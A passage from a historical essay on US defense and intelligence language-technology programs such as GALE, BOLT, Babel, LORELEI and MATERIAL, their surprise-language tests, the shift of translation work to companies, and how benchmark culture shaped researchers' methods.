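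The other companion program, MADCAT, dealt with captured papers such as letters, ledgers and annotated maps. MADCAT's software recognized the writing, and GALE's software translated it. DARPA first planned to cover Arabic and Chinese, but by 2010 it had narrowed the program to Arabic, with plans to extend it to Dari, Pashto and Urdu, which use versions of the same script.

Handwriting was much harder than broadcast news. Boland reports that in four years, accuracy rose from 40 percent of characters, or less than 5 percent of whole words, to between 60 and 65 percent, against a goal of 90 percent. Boland doesn't specify whether the later figure refers to characters or words, and the difference is large. A system that gets 65 percent of characters right, with independent errors, would get only about 12 percent of five-letter words right.

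## 2011 to 2021: Dialects and low-resource languages

By the end of GALE, DARPA's contractors could translate Arabic news reasonably well, but their systems did much worse on informal language, which is what most of the people soldiers and analysts want to understand use. Over the next ten years, DARPA and IARPA turned to dialect, chat and telephone calls, and then to languages for which hardly anyone had collected data.

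The second change came about because each new language took so much time and money that DARPA called covering all of them with existing methods "an unattainable goal". Officials also could not predict which language they would need in the next crisis.

### BOLT: informal Arabic and Chinese

DARPA started Broad Operational Language Translation (BOLT) in 2011 as a five-year successor to GALE, at first under Bonnie Dorr. It covered informal Chinese and Egyptian Arabic. Egyptian Arabic differs from the Modern Standard Arabic used in the news even in everyday words. "Now" is *al-an* in the standard language and *dilwa'ti* in Cairo, so a system's training data may not include *dilwa'ti* if it comes from newspapers. Many Egyptians also type messages in Latin letters, with digits for sounds English lacks. Dorr told Boland that translation is also difficult when speakers leave out the subject of a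 sentence, as they do in some languages. Chinese speakers often do this, and the system then has to infer who did something before it can write an English sentence.

The scoring stayed close to GALE's, with LDC staff correcting the machine translations. DARPA could therefore redirect its contractors from broadcast news to chat mainly by changing the material LDC collected.

A sister program, RATS, dealt with very noisy recordings. Dorr estimated that a linguist listening to a noisy channel had only a 0.5 to 2.5 percent chance of finding relevant material. RATS aimed to raise that to 90 percent within three years.

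### Babel: finding a word in a phone call

IARPA's Babel program, which ran from 2012 to 2016, developed systems for searching recorded calls. An analyst would type a word, and the system would list the places where someone said it. The program did not include translation. Each year ended with a test on a different surprise language: Vietnamese, Tamil, Swahili and Georgian.

The score for one keyword depended on the share of its occurrences that the system missed and on the number of false alarms per second of speech:

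**Score = 1 − (miss rate + 999.9 × false alarm rate)**

In ten hours (36,000 seconds) of calls, each false alarm lowered a keyword's score by about 0.028. A system that found half the occurrences of a keyword and raised seven false alarms would have scored about 0.3, IARPA's initial target. The final score was an average over keywords, so a rare name counted as much as a common word.

IARPA made the task harder by giving teams less data and less time with each surprise language. Teams had about 80 hours of transcribed calls per language at the start and 40 at the end, and one test condition allowed only three hours. Systems coped with poor transcripts partly by keeping the recognizer's second and third guesses, so they could find a word even when the transcript had it wrong.

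### LORELEI's language packs

DARPA designed its Low Resource Languages for Emergent Incidents (LORELEI) program for people such as an American officer who reads only English and, while planning earthquake relief, needs to know which towns have no water. Even a perfect translation would give that officer too much to read, so DARPA wanted systems that could pick out names, topics and needs, starting 24 hours after a language became important. DARPA's *LORELEI Imagines Rapid Automated Language Toolkit* (2015) lists 13 organizations with first-phase contracts. Program manager Boyan Onyshkevych wanted their systems to apply what they had learned from other languages to a new one.

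*Basic Language Resources for 31 Languages (Plus English)* (Tracey and Strassel, 2020) describes the two kinds of data that LDC prepared. Packs for 24 "representative" languages gave researchers material for learning how to transfer methods between languages. Each pack was supposed to have at least two million words of text, 900,000 words with translations, a dictionary of 10,000 entries and a short grammar. LDC also had the same 100,000 words of English translated into all 24 languages, so that researchers could compare the languages directly. Seven smaller "incident" packs were for the tests, and DARPA kept each pack's language secret until its test began.

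*Corpus Building for Low Resource Languages in the DARPA LORELEI Program* (Tracey, Strassel and colleagues, 2019) reports 1.25 billion words of text for Russian but only 600,000 for Wolof, a language of Senegal. LDC found 68 percent of the translated text on the web, bought 27 percent from translation companies and got only 5 percent from online crowd workers. In the first year, it sought crowd workers for ten languages but got good results only for Spanish, Arabic and Russian, which needed the help least.

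The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) began publishing the finished language packs in 2020 and offered LORELEI data free for a year for COVID-19 research. Outsiders waited longer for some of the test data. *LORELEI Uyghur Incident Language Pack* (2024) came out eight years after the Uyghur test.

### Situation frames

LORELEI's new task was to fill in a "situation frame", a structured record of a need or problem in one place. Tracey and Strassel give the example of a report that a landslide has flattened the village of Guinsaugon, on the Philippine island of Leyte, and destroyed its housing. The correct record looks like this:

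| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of need | Shelter, infrastructure |
| Place | Guinsaugon |
| Status | Current |
| Scope | Large |
| Severity | High |

There were eight types of need: evacuation, food, infrastructure, medical help, search and rescue, shelter, utilities, and water. The other three types were civil unrest or widespread crime, terrorism or other extreme violence, and regime change. DARPA presented LORELEI mainly as a tool for disaster relief, but these last three would interest an intelligence analyst at least as much as they would an aid worker.

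People also found the task hard. In the first year, native speakers who filled in frames for the same documents agreed less than 60 percent of the time. More than one answer was often defensible, because one reader would infer a need that another did not, so LDC gave NIST several people's answers to score against. It also replaced the question of whether a situation was urgent, on which people often disagreed, with separate ratings of scope and severity.

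NIST scored locations strictly, so a system got no credit for naming the county if the correct answer was Reston, Virginia. From 2018, the main score depended on whether a system ranked the most serious situations first after combining the frames from many documents. This was closer to what a relief planner needs than scoring each document separately.

### The surprise tests of 2016 to 2019

NIST tested the systems every summer in a series called LoReHLT. Teams had to produce situation frames, translate text and find names, and from 2017 they also had to link each name to a database entry. DARPA and NIST planned the tests for LORELEI's contractors but opened them to everyone to encourage research on the problem (Christianson, Duncan and Onyshkevych, 2018, *Overview of the DARPA LORELEI Program*). Eight teams took part in the first evaluation.

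The deadlines got much tighter. NIST planned three deadlines for the first test (NIST, 2016) and later replaced them with two (NIST, 2018). The speaker numbers in the table are approximate.

| Year | Surprise languages (native speakers) | Deadlines after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Uyghur (10 million) | 7, 14 and 30 days |
| 2017 | Tigrinya (8 million), Oromo (over 35 million) | Three deadlines |
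| 2018 | Kinyarwanda (12 million), Sinhala (16 million) | 24 hours and 9 days |
| 2019 | Odia (38 million), Ilocano (9 million) | 24 hours and 9 days |

In 2018, teams downloaded all the data in encrypted form a few days early. When LDC announced the languages, NIST released the keys to the test documents and to a first set of training data from before the disaster. After the first deadline, NIST released the keys to text from during and after the disaster. Because the disasters were real past events, NIST barred teams from searching for news about them.

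For each language and task, a team could consult a native speaker remotely for up to five hours, with at most one of those hours before the first deadline. The speaker could not be a professional linguist, and the team could not ask about the disaster.

Because the languages changed every year, a higher score could mean only that the language was easier. NIST therefore had LORELEI's contractors repeat the 2016 Uyghur test in 2018. The only new Uyghur data they could use was what they learned in another hour with a native speaker, so any gain would have to come mostly from better methods.

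### What the teams achieved in a day and in nine days

The University of Pennsylvania team had some of the best results in 2019. *University of Pennsylvania LoReHLT 2019 Submission* (Mayhew, Tsygankova and colleagues, 2019) gives the team's scores at both deadlines. The score for finding names, F1, combines the share of names that a system finds with the share of its answers that are right. The maximum score on both tasks is 100.

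| Task | After 24 hours | After 9 days |
|---|---|---|
| Odia: finding names | 14.2 | 79.4 |
| Odia: finding and linking names | 8.2 | 56.6 |
| Ilocano: finding names | 70.9 | 79.5 |
| Ilocano: finding and linking names | 34.6 | 54.7 |

A system that scores 79 at finding names is useful for sorting documents. First-day scores depended heavily on the language. Ilocano uses the Latin alphabet and resembles Tagalog. The team started from a Google language model trained on 104 languages, including Tagalog, and then trained it to find names, using almost entirely English, Spanish, Indonesian and Tagalog examples. The resulting system got the best Ilocano score of any team on the first day. Odia has its own script, which Google's model did not cover, so the model would have treated nearly every word as unknown.

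Situation frames remained much harder. The Pennsylvania team had the top score for identifying the type of situation in Odia documents, at 37.8, while the median was about 18. When the place also had to be right, none of the team's entries scored above 17. People disagree so often on this task that a score of 100 is unrealistic, but a relief planner could not have relied on these results without checking them.

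The best evidence on translation comes from a 2018 team led by the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. *ELISA System Description for LoReHLT 2018*, by Cardenas, Gowda and colleagues, reports BLEU scores on the team's own test sets, which the team changed between the deadlines. The last column shows scores on a few pages of disaster reports and news that native speakers translated during the test.

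| Language | 24 hours | 9 days | 9 days, native speakers' translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 18.1 | 31.5 | 7.2 |
| Sinhala | 4.8 | 12.2 | 11.9 |

The Kinyarwanda system scored well on the team's main test set because both that set and the training data were mostly religious text. Its score fell by more than three quarters on 52 sentences about floods, unrest and drought. So small a sample gives only a rough estimate, but the drop is too large to ignore. The Cebuano systems of 2003 had the same problem with Bible text.

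The Sinhala scores had a different weakness. In the last hour of the sessions, a native speaker found that about half of the news articles in the test set were probably not real translations of their English counterparts.

### Which methods worked

The teams spent much of their time repairing data. Cardenas and colleagues found no valid English match for 46 percent of the Sinhala segments in the supplied translations and 18 percent of the Kinyarwanda ones. They began cleaning the data about 14 hours into the test, too late for the first deadline. Chaudhary, Dalmia and colleagues also had to realign the text before they could use it (*The ARIEL-CMU Systems for LoReHLT18*, 2019).

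Transfer from other languages helped most when a team had little data of its own. Before the 2018 test, Chaudhary's team at Carnegie Mellon trained one translation model on text from 1,095 languages, paired with English. Once the team knew which surprise languages were in the test, it continued training the model on them. On the team's small set of translations by native speakers, this worked much better than training a new model from scratch, even with data from related languages added.

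For speech, a closely related language was more useful than a mixture of distant ones. The team first trained a Kinyarwanda speech recognizer on recordings of the Bible, but it failed because the audio and text did not line up. A recognizer based on English, Turkish, Spanish, Czech and Mandarin broadcasts did better. The final version used Swahili, which shares many sounds with Kinyarwanda. Its training data included the calls that IARPA had collected for Babel and about 550 short recordings made with the help of native speakers.

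Related languages became less useful as teams collected more data. In the Pennsylvania team's early Odia experiments, a system trained only on Bengali and Hindi found names slightly better than one trained only on the native speakers' Odia examples. In the final test, adding the related languages and English raised the Odia score by only 0.4 points. The official scores that Mayhew and colleagues list show a gain of 3.3 points for Ilocano, although their text describes that result the other way round.

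People who did not know a language were surprisingly helpful at marking names in it, but much less so at translating it. Members of the Pennsylvania team, none of whom knew Odia or Ilocano, marked what looked like names, and native speakers then corrected the markings. This used the five or six hours with a native speaker more efficiently than having the speaker mark the names from scratch. Cardenas's team had English speakers mark names in more than 13,000 Kinyarwanda and Sinhala sentences with the help of dictionaries and other aids. When it asked non-speakers to translate in a similar way, they produced fewer than 1,000 usable words in the whole test, while two native speakers translated about 2,000 words of Sinhala in four hours.

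### MATERIAL: Lithuanian in nine working days

IARPA's search program, MATERIAL, also used surprise languages, but it gave teams transcribed phone calls to build speech recognizers with. One team, led by the University of Maryland, treated a practice language as a surprise to see how fast it could build a complete system. Oard and colleagues recorded the team's progress almost hour by hour.

The team received the Lithuanian data at 2:43 p.m. on April 1, 2019. Software had already identified the language by the time IARPA named it an hour and a half later. The team had 42,635 sentences with English translations and about 60 hours of transcribed phone calls. The next day it had a simple search system and a speech recognizer with a word error rate of 55 percent. By April 9 the error rate had fallen to 36 percent.

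MATERIAL's main score subtracted the miss rate and 40 times the false alarm rate from 1. A system that returned nothing scored zero, and the lowest possible score was −40. The team's first system, which searched only text, scored 0.21. A version that also searched speech and used additional translated text from the web scored 0.40. A combination of four search systems scored 0.47 on a second set of documents.

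The score fell to 0.19 when crowd workers used the English summaries to discard irrelevant documents. When the team made the summaries from human transcripts and translations instead, the score was still only 0.34, so bad translation explains only about half of the loss. The rest came from how the system summarized the documents and how people judged the summaries.

### Which languages the agencies chose

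| Program | Languages |
|---|---|
| BOLT | Egyptian Arabic, Chinese |
| Babel | 26, including Amharic, Assamese, Bengali, Cantonese, Cebuano, Dholuo, Georgian, Guarani, Haitian Creole, Igbo, Javanese, Kazakh, Kurmanji Kurdish, Lao, Lithuanian, Mongolian, Pashto, Swahili, Tagalog, Tamil, Telugu, Tok Pisin, Turkish, Vietnamese and Zulu |
| LORELEI, representative | Akan, Amharic, Arabic, Bengali, Farsi, Hausa, Hindi, Hungarian, Indonesian, Mandarin, Russian, Somali, Spanish, Swahili, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai, Turkish, Ukrainian, Uzbek, Vietnamese, Wolof, Yoruba, Zulu |
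| LORELEI, incident | Ilocano, Kinyarwanda, Odia, Oromo, Sinhala, Tigrinya, Uyghur |
| MATERIAL | Bulgarian, Farsi, Georgian, Kazakh, Lithuanian, Pashto, Somali, Swahili, Tagalog |

The number of speakers explains little about which languages these programs covered. LORELEI had no language pack for Punjabi or Marathi, each with more than 80 million speakers, but it had one for Wolof, with about five million. Lithuanian, with about three million, was in both Babel and MATERIAL.

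Military interest better explains some of the choices. American forces were fighting or advising in places where people speak Pashto, Somali, Arabic and Kurmanji Kurdish. Uyghur is spoken in a Chinese region of great political interest to the US government, and Hausa is widely spoken in the part of Nigeria where Boko Haram was active. But it is hard to find a military reason for choosing Guarani or Zulu. Tracey and Strassel say that LDC's representative languages had to cover many language families, grammatical types and regions, which would explain why Hungarian was included.

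LORELEI's language list only partly matches its humanitarian purpose. It included several languages of the Philippines and the Horn of Africa, where disasters are common. It left out Haitian Creole and Nepali, although earthquakes had struck Haiti in 2010 and Nepal in April 2015, months before DARPA announced the first contracts.

Earlier choices of language probably influenced later ones as well. Six of MATERIAL's nine languages had already been in Babel, so IARPA had transcribed phone calls for them. Reusing those recordings was cheaper than making new ones, so a language chosen in 2012 had a better chance of getting more work in 2019.

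### How close LORELEI came to "any language"

DARPA had wanted to get useful information from any language within 24 hours. By 2019 a good team could find most of the names in an unfamiliar language after nine days, and in Ilocano it could nearly do so after one. This was a large improvement on the years of work each language had previously required. But the system was nearly useless on the first day in Odia, and translation and situation frames were still weak after nine days in the languages tested.

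The tests were also easier than a real emergency in some respects. LDC had gathered the text and dictionaries in advance, and DARPA had arranged for native speakers. Every surprise language had to have a relative among the representative languages, as Ilocano had Tagalog. The teams would have had no such help in a crisis in Georgia, because none of the 24 languages is related to Georgian.

LDC could not always find enough data even under these conditions. It wanted 300,000 words of translated text for each surprise language and fell short for Tigrinya and Oromo, which have millions of speakers. Most of the world's languages are far smaller. LDC also excluded languages that most speakers do not regularly read and write, since it needed large amounts of digital text. LORELEI's results therefore provide little evidence about such languages, although an aid worker or soldier would have particular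 trouble finding an interpreter for many of them.

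## 2006 to 2026: Companies take the lead, and which languages are served now

In 2001, Google began offering translation between English and eight other languages, using commercial software that included Systran's. The results were poor and hardly improved. In Google's *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012), Franz Och recalls that a few of the company's engineers decided in 2003 to do better and called him. He was then working on DARPA projects at the University of Southern California and doubted that his statistical approach would work at Google's scale.

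He told Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011) that Google had noticed him through DARPA's yearly tests. At the university he had only a few machines, and his system took days to translate a single sentence. Google could offer its data centers, translated pages from across the web, and the millions of books it was scanning, many of which had good translations. Even at Google, an early version needed 1,000 machines for 40 hours to translate 1,000 sentences. A year later, the system could translate a sentence in less than a second.

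Google launched its own system in early 2006 with Chinese and then Arabic, the two languages of the DARPA tests, and added Russian in December. Xconomy reports that Google's team had started from the systems Och already had for these three languages. Och (2006) warned users in *Statistical machine translation live* that the system worked better on news than on novels, as one would expect of a system developed for tests on news articles.

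Google had less reason to begin with the large European languages because it could keep using its bought-in software for them. DARPA's choice of test languages probably explains why, among the others, Arabic came before Hindi or Turkish. NIST (2006) described its translation tests as a contribution to "the direction of research efforts". The tests also influenced a consumer product, which by 2012 got more than 92 percent of its traffic from outside the United States.

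### Which languages Google added next

By October 2007 Google had switched all its language pairs to its own system, and by 2012 it covered 64 languages. The main constraint was how much translated text the company could find. Kelman (2016), in *From Amharic to Xhosa, introducing Translate in 13 new languages*, explains that a new language had to have a written form and a significant number of translations on the web. About three million volunteers had helped fill the gaps, contributing about 200 million words. Kelman wrote that the service, with 103 languages, covered 99 percent of the online population. By that measure, Google had little to gain from adding languages whose speakers were mostly offline.

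The table compares some of the agencies' languages with the year in which Google added them.

| Language | Agency program | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Arabic | TIDES, from about 2000 | 2006 |
| Cebuano | TIDES rehearsal, 2003 | 2013 |
| Somali | LORELEI, from 2015 | 2013 |
| Pashto | Babylon, about 2002 | 2016 |
| Kurmanji Kurdish | Babel, 2012 to 2016 | 2016 |
| Uyghur | LORELEI test, 2016 | 2020 |
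| Tigrinya, Oromo | LORELEI test, 2017 | 2022 |
| Kinyarwanda | LORELEI test, 2018 | 2020 |
| Odia | LORELEI test, 2019 | 2020 |
| Ilocano | LORELEI test, 2019 | 2022 |

The agencies were well ahead of companies on Pashto, which soldiers needed long before there was much of it on the web. But Google (2013) announced support for Somali, along with Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Zulu, almost four years before MATERIAL's teams began work. The same batch included Punjabi and Nepali, which LORELEI later left out.

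When DARPA tested LORELEI's seven surprise languages, Google Translate supported only Sinhala. It added the other six between less than a year and about five years later. Three of the five languages announced in *Google Translate adds five languages* (Caswell, 2020) had recently been surprise languages. Caswell credits better machine learning and volunteers for the additions. The overlap more likely arose because DARPA and Google had both reached the languages with millions of speakers and little text online than because one was following the other.

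Those five were Google's first additions in four years. The next large group needed a method that did not depend on translated text. *Unlocking Zero-Resource Machine Translation to Support New Languages in Google Translate* (Caswell and Bapna, 2022) describes a single model trained on plain text in 1,138 languages, with translations for only 112 of them. For the plain text, the model had to restore sentences with some words removed. A marker in the input set the output language for both this task and translation. This made restoring incomplete French nearly the same task as translating into French, and the model could translate languages for which it had no translated examples.

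Google added 24 languages this way, including Tigrinya, Oromo and Ilocano. Caswell and Bapna warned that translation quality for these languages was still far below that for larger ones. They also conceded that translation services had until then been "overwhelmingly European" and had largely overlooked Africa and the Americas. DARPA was paying for similar research four years earlier, in 2018, when Carnegie Mellon's LORELEI team trained a translation model on 1,095 languages. But Google was doing its own research on such models and may well have arrived at the method without the DARPA-funded work.

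In 2024 Google used PaLM 2, a general language model, to add 110 languages to Google Translate at once (Caswell, 2024, *110 new languages are coming to Google Translate*). By November 2026 the service covered 249 languages and varieties.

### Europe as a comparison

Europe gives a partial picture of what might have happened without DARPA. The European Union has to publish laws and other official documents in all its official languages, and its parliament translated its debates for many years. Researchers could use these translations for free. Philipp Koehn, one of the critics of BLEU, collected the debates in a data set called Europarl. In 2005 he used it to build 110 translation systems, covering every pair of 11 languages in both directions. The best, from Spanish to French, had a BLEU score of about 40, and the worst, from Dutch to Finnish, about 10.

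WMT, a yearly series of tests that grew out of a 2005 workshop, did for European languages much of what NIST's tests did for Arabic and Chinese. The European Commission helped pay for it, as did DARPA through GALE. The European researchers also used BLEU and Och's training method. So although Europe chose which languages to work on, its research was never fully independent of American defense money.

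*Overview of Statistical MT* (2006), a conference tutorial, estimates how much text was available in both English and another language. Chinese, Arabic and French each had about 200 million words. Italian, Danish and Finnish had about 30 million, largely from parliaments and governments. Bengali and Uzbek had far less, although Bengali has roughly forty times as many speakers as Danish. According to the tutorial, most statistical translation research focused on European languages, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic.

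Arabic is the only language on that list from outside Europe and East Asia, which fits the idea that DARPA's choice mattered. But Arabic is also an official language of the United Nations, and Google used the UN's translated documents in its first system. Without DARPA, researchers would still have had plenty of Arabic text, but not the translated news, the regular test or the contracts that made Arabic worth several years of their time.

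A duty to translate can do a lot for a small language, as Maltese shows. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a study from the translation company RWS, lists each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Maltese and Kinyarwanda each have about 0.003 percent. Kinyarwanda has 13 million speakers and Maltese has half a million, yet Google Translate added Maltese in 2009 and Kinyarwanda in 2020. The most likely reason is that Malta joined the European Union in 2004, which produced a steady supply of documents in both Maltese and English without anyone having to pick Maltese as a research priority.

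### Neural networks and who paid for them

In the 2010s, neural networks replaced most of the statistical methods that had won DARPA's tests. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on examples until the outputs come out right. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) traces the revival to better training methods, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published in 2006, and to fast graphics processors. Hinton and Yann LeCun had kept working on neural networks when they were out of fashion.

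Most of the early money for neural networks came from outside the American language programs. Hinton worked in Toronto, largely on Canadian public research funds, and LeCun had developed his networks at Bell Laboratories. DARPA started a program called Deep Learning around 2009, after the revival was under way.

Speech recognition changed first. In 2011 Frank Seide and two colleagues at Microsoft used a deep neural network for the part of a recognizer that matches sounds. The word error rate fell from 27.4 to 18.5 percent on telephone calls from a 2003 NIST test for EARS, so a company was now making the progress and measuring it with material that DARPA had paid for. Church and Liberman report that some colleagues think researchers had been slow to accept neural networks because they had no way to check whether the idea was good. They add that shared benchmarks have helped.

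Defense money had a more direct part in translation. In 2014 Jacob Devlin and colleagues at BBN, working under BOLT, added a neural network to a statistical system. The network predicted each English word from the three English words before it and eleven words around the matching place in the foreign sentence. Earlier systems had mostly used short phrases, so they could miss relevant context a few words away. The network raised an already strong system's BLEU score on NIST's 2012 Arabic test by 3 points.

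In the same year, researchers at Google and at the University of Montreal published systems in which a neural network did the whole translation. BBN's combination, which DARPA had funded, was a real improvement to the older kind of system, but the new systems soon made both obsolete. Google began moving its service to neural translation in November 2016.

Devlin later moved to Google and led the work on BERT, a language model that researchers adapted to many tasks. In 2019 the University of Pennsylvania's LORELEI team, a DARPA contractor, built its Ilocano system on BERT's multilingual version. Fourteen years earlier, Google had trained its test entry on data made for DARPA's programs.

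Companies seldom publish what they spend on translation or speech, so it is hard to say exactly when they began to outspend the agencies. GALE, a large program by DARPA's standards, cost about $42 million a year. OpenAI's chief executive said that training GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million. GPT-4 is a general model, which can translate because it was trained on text in many languages. All 53 models in M-GATE come from companies, most of which built them for reasons that had little to do with translation.

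### What became of the agencies' data

Researchers still used some of the agencies' data after the programs ended. LDC shared material from TIDES and GALE with the entrants in NIST's open translation tests, most of whom had no DARPA contract. Facebook trained XLS-R, a speech model it published in 2021, partly on Babel's telephone calls. The model learned general patterns from 436,000 hours of untranscribed recordings in 128 languages, and researchers could then train it further for a particular language with a small amount of transcribed speech.

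Babel supplied about 1,000 of those hours, or 0.2 percent, in 17 African and Asian languages. Recordings of the European Parliament supplied 372,000 hours, or 85 percent. Babel's share was more useful than its size suggests because it was ordinary conversation in languages otherwise scarce in the collection. Facebook's researchers also used Babel calls to test the model on languages such as Assamese and Lao.

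LORELEI's data reached the public more slowly. LDC published the Uyghur pack four years after Google began translating Uyghur, too late to have helped Google add the language. Earlier release might have made a difference, particularly for university groups that lacked a company's resources for searching the web.

### How well current models handle many languages

In 2020 Pratik Joshi and colleagues sorted about 2,500 languages by how much data existed for each. They put 2,191 in the lowest class, which had almost no data, and only seven in the highest: English, Spanish, German, French, Japanese, Mandarin and Arabic. They counted annotated data partly from LDC's catalog, so Arabic ranked that high partly because DARPA had paid LDC to produce Arabic data. Two years later Damián Blasi and colleagues found that the wealth of a language's speakers predicted the amount of research on it better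 than the number of speakers did.

The web is similarly lopsided. Icelandic has 370,000 speakers and 0.038 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, while Tigrinya has ten million speakers and 0.001 percent. Burkert and colleagues caution that the archive probably undercounts languages in other scripts, including Tigrinya, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The best models of 2026 do much better in small languages than this suggests. One way to test them is to have a model translate an English text into another language and back, then compare the two English versions. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) sent text through sequences of several languages. Google's Gemini-3-Flash scored 93.0 on languages with a lot of data and 79.4 on those with little. The next-best model scored 64.4 on the languages with little data.

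*DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asia, shows the same split. The newer Gemini-3.7-Flash's score fell only from 87.9 in English to 81.7 in low-resource languages. The differences between models were clearer in translation, where lower scores are better. The best proprietary models scored 2.4 for high-resource languages and 3.5 for low-resource ones. Gemma-3-27B, which anyone can download, was close behind at 2.9 for high-resource languages but scored 6.1 for low-resource ones.

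Models are weaker at grammar. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) used a test on which guessing would score 50 percent. The largest downloadable models scored 60 to 69 percent in the languages with the least data, while the best of them scored almost 99 percent in the languages with the most data. Training raw models to be assistants lowered the scores, especially in languages with little data.

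M-GATE's linguists wrote sentences to trick language models and asked the models which ones contained an error. The best model scored 0.36, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score understates how well the models handle ordinary text, because the linguists kept the hardest sentences. But it shows that a model can translate competently without reliably detecting errors in the language.

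A model may also understand a language that it cannot write. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe a Meta system that translates from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200 with at least some success. They estimate that it doubles the number of languages that models understand sufficiently well, from about 200 to more than 400. Much of the testing used Bible translations, which were also nearly all that the Cebuano teams had on their first day in 2003. Better understanding helps an intelligence analyst who needs foreign messages translated into English more than a Cebuano speaker who needs English instructions translated into Cebuano.

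Speech products cover fewer languages than text products. In October 2026 Google (2026) expanded live speech translation in its video meetings to 63 languages, about a quarter of the number it offers for text. Research systems cover many more; in 2025 Meta released a speech recognizer for more than 1,600 languages and reported a character error rate below 10 percent for 78 percent of them. But much of the available speech in rare languages is people reading aloud, so these results are weaker evidence of performance on the noisy telephone calls that Babel focused on.

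### Did the agencies' languages end up better served?

A fair answer would require comparing the languages the agencies chose with others similar in size, wealth and available text. M-GATE has another purpose, and it covers Arabic and Tigrinya but not Pashto, Somali or Uyghur. But its figures on speakers and web pages allow a rough comparison of three pairs of languages. In each pair, Babel or LORELEI covered the first language, and none of the four main programs of the 2010s covered the second.

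| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of web pages | Program | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assamese | 24 | 0.004% | Babel | 2022 |
| Nepali | 32 | 0.053% | None | 2013 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | LORELEI | 2020 |
| Khmer | 17 | 0.009% | None | 2013 |
| Guarani | 6 | 0.001% | Babel | 2022 |
| Kyrgyz | 5 | 0.013% | None | 2016 |

Google added the language without a program first in all three pairs, by six to nine years. The agencies looked for languages with little data, which Google would have added late anyway, so the gap doesn't show that the programs were useless. Three pairs are also too few to settle much. But if the programs had given their languages a large commercial advantage, it should be visible in this table.

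Translation scores show the same pattern. Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between how well models translate a language and the logarithm of its share of web pages. That share accounts for about three quarters of the variation between languages, which leaves about a quarter for differences in grammar and script, companies' own priorities and any lasting effect of defense funding. Burkert and colleagues also find that the gap for low-resource languages is narrowing with each generation of models.

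African languages provide a further check, since LORELEI prepared packs for Swahili, Zulu, Hausa, Yoruba and Wolof. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested several models on 14 African languages. Of these five, the models did best in Swahili, next best in Zulu and Hausa, and poorly in Wolof and Yoruba. DARPA had provided the same kind of pack for all five, so the packs evidently did not make up for differences in what was available from other sources.

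Speakers of languages with little data also pay more. Companies charge by the number of fragments their software splits a text into, and the software splits unfamiliar scripts into more fragments. Per character, Tigrinya costs 3.4 times as much as English with Google's models and at least ten times as much with Mistral's and Nvidia's. Part of the difference arises because a Tigrinya character stands for a whole syllable, but that cannot explain why one company's models split the same text into three times as many fragments as another's.

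Arabic is the best candidate for a lasting effect of defense funding. Burkert and colleagues place it in their top group because every leading AI company gives it dedicated training and testing, even though it has a smaller share of the web than Czech or Indonesian. DARPA's years of work on Arabic may have contributed to this attention. But Arabic also has 370 million speakers, and the customers for Arabic products include several rich governments, which would be reason enough for a company to support the language today.

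## What the yearly tests did to researchers and their methods

Speech and translation researchers had spent about twenty years preparing for DARPA-funded tests by the time companies took over most of the work. The tests changed how researchers chose problems and what they counted as good research. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and participants' essays, so it is better evidence of how the change felt than of what caused it.

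### Patient money and yearly metrics

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch et al., 2023) draws on interviews with 26 language technology researchers. The senior ones remembered a time of "patient money", when DARPA asked for no deliverables or statement of work. Researchers showed each other small demonstrations, and success meant someone said "Oh my God it does that?" One interviewee said this changed because of Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and whose attitude every year was "show me the metrics".

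That date is too late for speech research, which DARPA had been testing regularly since 1987. Other interviewees named Charles Wayne and his colleague Allen Sears. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) credits Sears with proposing the tests in 1985 and Wayne with organizing the first one. The change under Tether was probably in the penalty for a bad score. GALE began while he was director, and its teams could lose their contracts if they missed a yearly target.

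The long-term funding had also gone to rather few people. Koch and Peterson describe grants of two to three million dollars a year, with few conditions, to leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford recalled an "in" group, mostly the founders of artificial intelligence and their students, whose members also helped the agency plan its next projects. Program managers in the 1980s often lacked the expertise to judge the results. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they watched whether speakers seemed nervous and how the other grantees reacted.

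Some of the early funding also came with strict targets. The 1971 speech program had a required vocabulary, a deadline and a maximum error rate. The interviewees were remembering only one part of DARPA, probably the most comfortable one for researchers.

Some researchers complained that yearly metrics cut off ideas that did not score well at once, especially neural networks, which stayed out of favor until about 2011. This is plausible, since a team that may lose its contract next summer has little reason to spend three years on a method that currently does worse. But neural networks were also hard to train in those years. Koch and Peterson explain that training one took many attempts, could end in a poor solution, and was very slow on ordinary processors. Researchers showed only in the late 2000s that graphics chips could greatly speed up training, and large sets of labeled examples arrived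 at about the same time. DARPA could have kept more people working on neural networks through the 1990s, but they would still have lacked the chips and the data. More patience might have brought the revival forward by a few years, but probably not by decades.

A test also helped end the neglect of neural networks. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet contest, in which systems label photographs, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its rivals'. Its design was similar to one Yann LeCun had published in 1989, but it was far larger. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma" around neural networks and thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without such a result.

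Other interviewees were glad of the tests because measurement had helped the field give up methods admired for their "elegance" that performed badly. For example, according to Koch and Peterson, BBN's statistical system narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon in the first DARPA speech test in 1987, and the statistical approach won clearly the next year against more competitors. John Makhoul of BBN remembers that linguists had dismissed the approach as "dumb engineering".

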